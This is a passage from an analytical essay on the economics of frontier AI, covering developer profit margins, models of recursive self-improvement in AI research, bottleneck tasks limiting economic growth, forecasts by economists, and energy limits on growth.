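| Pharmaceuticals | Novartis | 20 percent | 29 percent |
| Aircraft engines | GE Aerospace | 4 to 8 percent, depending on whether work paid for by customers counts | 21 percent |
| Airlines | World industry | close to zero | 6 percent |

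Anthropic had an operating margin of minus 3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It spent roughly 60 percent of its revenue on research and development in the first half of the year. To match the share Novartis spends, it would have to cut that to about 20 percent without losing its customers.

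AI would resemble cloud computing if customers kept so much of their data, software and working practices with one supplier that switching would cost more than a cheaper rival could save them. AI agents that learn a company's procedures over several years might create this dependence. Even then, not every supplier would earn Amazon's margin. Google's smaller cloud business had an operating margin of 14 percent in 2024, after years of losses.

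In pharmaceuticals, each successful product has to pay for its own research and for the failures, much as in Amodei's account of AI models. Patents give the company years to recover that money before others can sell copies. When they expire, prices can collapse. The US Food and Drug Administration found in 2019 that prices fell by more than 95 percent once six or more generic versions were on sale. An AI developer has about four months before open-weight models catch up. AI would resemble pharmaceuticals only if something made that period much longer, such as effective legal protection against distillation.

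Aircraft engines are a better answer to Patel than cloud computing. Engines improve slowly, but their makers stay profitable because the materials and manufacturing methods are very hard to copy and regulators have to certify each design. Airlines also buy parts and maintenance for decades after buying an engine. AI would resemble this industry if the knowledge needed to build a good model stayed inside a few firms, and if customers or regulators required long and costly approval before anyone could replace one model with another. Distillation makes it harder to keep that knowledge inside a few firms, because a developer that sells a model's answers also gives rivals material to train on.

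Airlines sell similar seats on aircraft they have already committed to pay for. An empty seat earns nothing, so an airline will often sell it for little more than the cost of carrying one more passenger. Plane and engine makers do most of the research. AI developers would end up in the same position if open-weight models gave everyone similar capability and the developers had more compute than they had demand for. Anthropic already has fixed spending commitments. How close its product comes to being identical to its rivals' depends on how much better its models can still become and how long rivals take to match them.

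## Whether AI that improves AI would keep progress from levelling off

A developer on a flat budget can stay ahead of cheaper rivals only if something other than spending keeps improving its models. Better chips would help, but rivals can buy those too. The other possibility is the research loop, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Most people now call it recursive self-improvement. According to a note by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for AI research done without humans.

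### The research equation

Many models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard, with a doubling of *A* halving that amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by this measure, software improved about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system.

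*E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1 percent, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If effort stays constant, each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before, or twice as long if *β* is 1.

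Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers a firm can run depends on how many chips it has and how efficiently its software uses them. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows if *λ* is smaller.

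The table works this out with *λ* equal to 1. It measures time in multiples of the first doubling.

| *β* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 percent shorter | 5.8 | *A* reaches infinity at 7.7 |
| 1 | The same | 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.25 | 19 percent longer | 24.6 | Growth keeps slowing |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 / (1 − 0.87)).

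Progress need not level off even in the bottom row. The table assumes a fixed amount of compute, but better chips would add compute even on a flat budget. If effort is proportional to compute times *A*, and *β* is greater than *λ*, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/(*β* − *λ*) times the growth rate of compute. With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 1.25, this multiple is four, so if compute grew by 30 percent a year, software would improve about 2.9-fold a year, close to its recent pace. With *β* at 1.5, it would improve 1.7-fold. A loop too weak to cause an explosion could still keep models improving for as long as chips did, provided that AI could do all the research and the two exponents stayed the same.

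### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the 1960 paper, and the date has now passed.

The research equation will fail in the same way before *A* becomes infinite. Physical limits would eventually make it fail, but Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time each round of improvement takes would do so sooner. Someone has to train a new model and put it to work before it can improve its successor. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If it can never fall below, say, a month, there are at most twelve rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become. *A*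 could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

Growth can still be extremely fast without that. One example of Ord's is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*)

Here the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubled every year and *A* started at 2, *A* would be 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. It would eventually overtake any exponential curve. This could happen if the number of AI researchers grew with *A* and each became slightly more productive as their number rose. Ord thinks this form is a narrow possibility when the loop runs continuously, but that when a strong loop runs in rounds, it normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

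Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay before better software increases research effort. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity from their equation. With a three-month delay and exponents from a recent estimate, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would become ten-thousandfold in about half a year, so the lack of a singularity would make little practical difference to a business. The speed of the feedback loop matters more, and it depends partly on how long training runs and experiments take.

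### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, so *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is therefore the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at threefold a year. The software figure comes from a 2024 study of language models, and the effort figure from the growth of staff and experimental compute at AI developers. This makes the ratio 1, which is the border between acceleration and slowdown. They don't treat the ratio as precise, since no developer publishes how it divides research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance.

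A working paper from September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, gives a higher estimate. Its many authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Li and colleagues report its central values as 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, a ratio of 1.39. With these values, if the first doubling took 4.5 months, the next would take 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be roughly ten times as fast as at the start.

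The *λ* value of 1.40 is surprising because Jones's model assumes that *λ* is at most 1, on the grounds that researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. The uncertainty is also large. The working paper cites an estimate with a 90 percent credible interval for *λ*/*β* from 0.73 to 2.09. If *β* is 1.01, each doubling would take 21 percent longer than the last at the low end of that interval and less than half as long at the high end.

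To illustrate what that interval implies, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to it, which gives a 74 percent chance that the ratio is above 1. Even if it is, there is a 15 percent chance that the explosion takes more than five years. If *λ* exceeded *β* by only 0.01, the equation would take about 145 times the first doubling time to reach infinity, or some 90 years at the recent pace of software progress. Over any period that matters to an investor, this would look like ordinary exponential growth.

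All these estimates come from a time when people did most of the research. They apply to automated research only if AI systems add to progress in the same way as human researchers.

### Do more researchers help without more chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes compute. The developers for which figures exist already use most of their research compute for something other than final training runs. If a firm suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might have little to do.

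The effect depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can readily stand in for the other. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and labour rises a thousandfold while experimental compute stays fixed:

- With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 266-fold.
- With an elasticity of 1, it rises about 32-fold.
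- With an elasticity of 0.5, it barely doubles, and no further increase in labour would take it past double.

In the last case the loop would soon stall. Software would then improve only as fast as additional compute allowed.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that it is unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. If a discovery made on a small model usually works on a large one, a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of useful experiments as software becomes more efficient. But if researchers have to test ideas near full scale, each experiment takes a larger share of the available compute as models grow.

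Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns, and that AI researchers could find ways around slow experiments and training runs. This is plausible up to a point. A firm with unlimited researchers could plan each experiment much more carefully, but it would still have to run the experiments whose results nobody can predict.

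AI research could also increase the supply of compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several areas of research that help one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, better AI software could speed up work on chips, which would then speed up work on software. The model assumes that tasks only humans can do never hold back overall growth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review), they acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Making chips and building data centres takes longer than rewriting software, so this loop would be slower than one involving only software.

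Bottlenecks can also exist within the software. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, in which progress accelerates and then stalls once the easy part is done. AI may be especially good at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making code run faster, and less good at choosing which ideas are worth testing. It might also get better at improving AI algorithms without getting much better at the work customers pay for, so research could accelerate while a developer's products improved only slowly.

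Inexpensive surveys could settle part of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How strong the loop is now

The condition that *λ* must exceed *β* applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, a 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by less than 1 percent. Call the actual increase *η* percent. Progress then sustains its own acceleration only if

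*η* × (*λ*/*β*) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *η* using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In past data, a tenfold gain in software efficiency added about 15 points to a model's score, so each extra point took roughly 15 percent more efficiency. If *λ*/*β* is 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

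Based on the productivity increases that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent since coding agents (programs that write and test code with little supervision) arrived. That makes *η* about 0.6. At this strength, the loop amplifies progress from other sources but can't replace them, so progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing. A gain from hiring more people or buying more chips leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original gain, these add up to about 2.5 times its size.

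This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, which differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. The table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year and nothing else in the calculation changed.

| Yearly improvement in software | *λ*/*β* | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
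|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7 percent |

At tenfold, the highest estimate on their list, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster, developers got less progress from each unit of it, which lowers *λ*/*β* and raises the gain needed for acceleration.

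METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 percent estimate is also an average over a period in which AI tools improved quickly, so the latest models may already be adding more. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average over that period, but much weaker evidence about whether it will do so in the next two years.

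### What AI developers report about their own research

Most of the direct evidence comes from companies that have an interest in appearing to make fast progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

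These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by only 35 percent. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. An agent's day may produce much less than a person's, so research effort had not necessarily quadrupled, and OpenAI acknowledges that human direction remains a bottleneck. It also warns that compute increased over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of any speed-up came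 from the agents.

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic document on its Claude Mythos Preview model that put the gain at roughly fourfold. Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are easier to count than productivity, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

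Test results are mixed too. Developers report that their models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks like these may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice.

In its prospectus, Anthropic makes using AI to improve AI its core plan and, by Mowshowitz's reading, claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close this loop. If that is right, Anthropic can't safely cut the share of its resources that goes to research just because progress has become expensive. But automating research would give it a lasting lead only if rivals could not do the same soon afterwards.

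### Whether anyone would notice in time

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell an accelerating loop from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and acceleration means the average wait between them gets shorter. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and knows how much each improvement would speed up the next if the loop were accelerating. Li and colleagues asked how many improvements the observer has to see to have at most a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer.

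The answer depends on how large the improvements are. The figures below use the working paper's central values for *λ* and *β* and a starting pace of about one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
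| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

When progress comes in many small improvements, an observer has more data and can detect a change in pace earlier. If it comes in a few big steps, the observer detects the change only after most of the time has passed. Li and colleagues do not offer these cases as forecasts, but the comparison shows that an early warning needs records of many small research gains, which outsiders rarely have. New flagship models would provide far fewer observations.

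A real observer would also have to decide what counts as an improvement, because an idea that works in one AI experiment may not improve the next model. AI-written mathematics has the same problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

Better data might not end the disagreement either. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that experts disagree about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who expects experiments to become the bottleneck can accept that AI now writes most of a developer's code and still predict a slowdown.

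## Whether faster AI research would become faster economic growth

Software is a small part of what an economy produces, so AI could speed up AI research enormously while total output grew only a little faster. Customers' budgets would then soon limit AI developers' revenue. Some economists think AI would go on to automate everything else and growth would explode. Others think the tasks only people can do would hold back the rest of the economy.

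### When machines can build more machines

Today, growth depends on workers as well as machines. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, it has fewer people to run each machine. In the standard textbook model, where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, the country's output rises by only 26 percent.

If machines could do all the work, including making and repairing other machines, doubling the machines would double output. The economy's growth rate would then be

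(share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of machines) − (share of machines that wear out each year)

Suppose production is fully automated, the economy invests a quarter of its output, $3 of machines produces $1 of goods a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows 3.3 percent a year, close to the world's present rate. If better technology lets the same $3 of machines produce $2 of goods, growth rises to 11.7 percent, and at $4 it reaches 28.3 percent. Full automation therefore doesn't cause a growth explosion by itself, but once labour no longer limits output, each improvement in the machines permanently raises the growth rate.

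Economists have found several sets of conditions under which growth explodes. Charles Jones, who published the research equation in 1995, studied AI as a form of automation in a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Automating the production of ideas matters because it keeps the machines improving without more human researchers.

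Nordhaus (2021) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that a singularity requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above 1 and the productivity of capital to keep growing exponentially. Firms can then keep replacing labour with cheaper capital. If the elasticity is below 1, labour takes a growing share of income as capital gets cheaper, and further improvements in capital make less and less difference.

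Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, improving machines eventually reach it, after 20 years in one scenario and five in another. If complexity has no maximum, and enough of the economy's work is highly complex, people always have something to do and wages can keep rising. Korinek and Suh add that scarce resources that can't be reproduced could slow growth even after full automation.

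In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive explosive growth without Nordhaus's condition on substitution. In their model, doing a task generates data, which trains AI to do that task better. AI then takes over more tasks, which raises both output and data. If nobody can add capital, this process is slow because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law. A share that had dropped to 10 percent after 20 years might take until year 200 to reach 1 percent. Once people can invest in more machines, data and capital reinforce each other, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

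That result holds even if tasks are strong complements and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. But it gives no date, and it assumes that enough data can raise a machine's productivity at every task without limit. A task that machines could never learn would bring the bottleneck back.

In the same model, progress could stay concentrated in AI itself if software tasks generate data that is mostly useful for other software tasks. As machines get better at software, using them elsewhere means giving up more software output, so faster progress in software can delay automation in the rest of the economy.

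Somebody also has to pay for the machines, and part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, which would shrink if machines took their jobs. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which the savings of those who own capital and AI cover the cost of further automation. If that cost is 25 percent of output, the owners have to save 42 percent of what they receive if they receive 60 percent of income, but only 28 percent if they receive 90 percent. Automation moves income towards the owners, which can help them reach breakaway, but the cost of further automation may rise too.

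### How bottleneck tasks limit output

A bottleneck task is one that nobody can automate or speed up. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When this elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another, just as more scanners can't make up for a shortage of nurses in a hospital.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task done, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Every amount starts at 1, so output starts at 1.

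Now suppose machines do 50 of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantities. The reciprocals for those tasks fall to zero, while the other 50 stay at 1. The average is 0.5, so output is 2. If the 50 freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers and a reciprocal of 0.5. The average falls to 0.25 and output rises to 4. Real machines cost something, so both figures are upper limits.

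| Share of tasks that machines do at no cost | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100 percent | No limit | No limit |

If people still do a share *h* of the tasks, the limits are 1/*h* and 1/*h*². Only complete automation removes them.

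Bottlenecks rule out infinite output, but they rule out a huge economy only if they are numerous or last a long time. If 90 percent of tasks were automated and the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise about a hundredfold, enough for the post-singularity path. That would take growth of 26 percent a year over 20 years, or less than 5 percent a year over a century.

Jones and Tonetti call these bottlenecks weak links. Their examples of tasks people might do for several more decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If machines never learned the last 5 percent of tasks, output would rise considerably, but growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at that 5 percent.

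They apply the same reasoning to the present American economy, using each industry's share of output in place of a count of tasks. If *s* is the share that machines take over with infinite productivity and *σ* is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2 percent of output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, automating all of it would raise output by only 2 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, might account for a third of output. Automating all of it would raise output by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 20 percent with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

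In these figures, the displaced workers stay idle. If they instead moved to physical tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, they would double the labour on those tasks. In the same model, with an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth.

### How quickly weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to workers at the average rate for American business since 1950, which they put at 3.6 percent a year. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate.

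In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 percent a year relative to workers. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. This version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so it describes an economy where growth has already begun to accelerate.

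The two versions are closer than they look. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, *Φ*, that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. If *n* is population growth and *Φ* is below 1, growth in their baseline case eventually settles at

*Φn* / (1 − *Φ*)

If population grows 1 percent a year and *Φ* is 0.95, its historical value, economic growth approaches 19 percent a year, though extremely slowly. If *Φ* is 0.9, growth approaches 9 percent. Above 1, growth explodes, and the computer industry's value is about 2. The historical value is so close to 1 that a modest error in the estimate could mean the true value is above 1.

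Errors are likely because nobody keeps records of which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks done by machines, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". The estimated share was 33 percent in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that ideas get harder to find much faster across the whole economy than recent estimates suggest for AI software.

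Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises the timing in Jones's scenarios. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent.

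Jones and Tonetti draw on the history of machines that each did only a few things. A combine harvester can't fix a boiler, so engineers had to remove weak links one at a time. An AI system that could learn any job, with robots to carry out the physical ones, might remove many at once. The last tasks left to humans would also be very expensive, so inventors would have a strong reason to automate them. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so even rapid progress would take time to show up in growth. A general-purpose AI without capable robots would leave most of the physical links in place.

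### The case for a modest effect

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI over the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated its effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He multiplied a few numbers:

- AI can affect about 20 percent of the work people do in the American economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work.
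- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent, the average from two experiments. That lowers the total cost of the task by about 14 percent, because labour is only part of it.

A 14 percent saving on 4.6 percent of the work raises productivity by about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and calculated about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work affected, the share automated and the saving, so doubling all three would raise his result eightfold, to about half a point a year, which would still keep growth in the familiar range.

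However, the inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that such low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, while high estimates assume AGI. Acemoglu's method also measures savings on existing work and leaves out any speed-up in research. It can show that the tools of 2024 would not transform the economy, but we can learn little from it about systems that could do most jobs.

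Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the time people and organisations take to adopt those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

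Their thesis is about how fast AI will spread, not how profitable AI companies will be. Developers could earn large profits even if AI took thirty years to spread, or none if it spread in five but competition pushed prices down to cost.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do a job. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, even though new employees need training and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI model could read a company's files in minutes, and the company could run as many copies of a good one as it wanted. If AI could do the job, it should be easier to take on than a person.

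This is a good objection to the comparison with electric motors, since an AI worker could fit into an office designed for people. It is weaker where employers need a regulator's permission, or where nobody has settled who is liable for mistakes. If Patel is right, the slow adoption of current models also suggests that they can't yet do most office work.

### Where Amodei's 10 to 20 percent fits

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent growth is far above Acemoglu's but well short of an explosion. He thinks both the models' capabilities and their use in business are growing exponentially, and that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, which an individual programmer can start using immediately but large companies adopt months later than startups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their managers have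 to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers.

Medicine would take longer. Even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them through regulators. Amodei pointed out that it took a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and that polio survives decades after a vaccine was discovered. He thinks robotics might take a year or two longer than office work. He also fears that growth could reach 50 percent in places connected to Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere.

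None of this produces the range of 10 to 20 percent, but the bottleneck model gives some idea of what growth that fast would require. Over ten years, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies output by 2.6, and 20 percent multiplies it by 6.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with freed workers moving to other tasks, machines would have to take over, at no cost, 38 percent of the tasks people now do to reach the lower growth rate and 60 percent to reach the higher one. With an elasticity of 0.3, the shares would be 49 and 72 percent.

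Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people fell from 28 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2023, a reduction of about a third. Even with the more favourable elasticity, automation would have to go about three to five times as fast to meet Amodei's forecast. AI that could do most office work might achieve that, but only if the displaced workers found useful work elsewhere. The required speed would be somewhat lower if growth also came from other sources, and higher if the machines cost money.

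### Signs of acceleration in the data

Nordhaus worked out how the economy should change before a singularity and looked for those changes in American data. For instance, productivity growth should rise, along with capital's share of income and the amount of capital per dollar of output. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows six indicators that Nordhaus proposed and uses fixed rules to decide whether each shows a take-off. It warns that these indicators are consistent with explosive growth but don't prove that it is coming. Capital's share of income, for example, could rise because companies gained more power over prices or wages.

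Other research gives mixed results on two of the indicators. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as Nordhaus's theory would predict. But they also cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, far below the 1 that Nordhaus's mechanism needs. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation and still become substitutes over time, as machines learn more tasks. This makes Young's estimate less important, because an elasticity from past data can't show whether that will happen.

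In February 2026, economists disagreed about whether AI was affecting the American economy. According to Fortune (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign of a productivity take-off, since fewer workers than first counted had produced the output. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

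The revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million, which raises output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent. An ordinary business cycle can also produce changes of that size. Slok allowed that AI might follow a "J-curve", where companies spend time and money reorganising before the benefits appear, but such a delay is hard to distinguish from no effect.

AI use may still be too limited to have much effect on national figures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that usage in America rose from about 30 percent at the end of 2024 to 36 percent a year later, but only 13 percent of working-age adults used AI every day. Workers used generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. If it had cut the time for that work by 27 percent, the figure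 Acemoglu used, it would have saved about 2 percent of all working time, spread over several years. These figures predate most of the growth in Anthropic's revenue during 2026.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected growth forecasts from 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual American growth of only 2.5 percent. Government and private forecasters typically predict 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

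O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts of AI's economic effects differ largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI and most economists don't. The survey suggests this is only part of the explanation. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to "moderate or rapid" AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), but the typical forecast still added less than one percentage point to growth. Many respondents evidently expected bottlenecks or slow adoption to limit how much that progress would raise growth. The survey closed in February 2026, so respondents had not seen Anthropic's revenue more than double in the following quarter.

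Technology companies' investment plans imply higher expectations, at least for their own industry. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending that forecasters project through 2027.

A boom of that size could leave the wider economy almost unchanged. If the AI sector made up 2 percent of output, as the software industry does, and the elasticity were 0.5, raising the sector's production 2.7-fold would increase total output by only 1.3 percent. The effect would be much greater if AI took over work in other industries.

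## How far growth could go, on Earth and in space

If AI and robots took over work in every industry, physical limits would eventually cap the size of the economy. Energy is the easiest of these limits to measure. People now use about 20 trillion watts from all sources. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 8,700 times as much power, and the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, is about 19 trillion times as much.

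### From today's energy use to the whole Sun

The table shows how long energy use would take to reach three limits. The figure for solar panels on all of Earth's land comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a post by the researcher Damon Binder.

| Energy supply | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2 percent growth | At 15 percent | At 30 percent | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
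| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 8.2 | 288 | 41 | 22 | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.1 | 458 | 65 | 35 | 13 |
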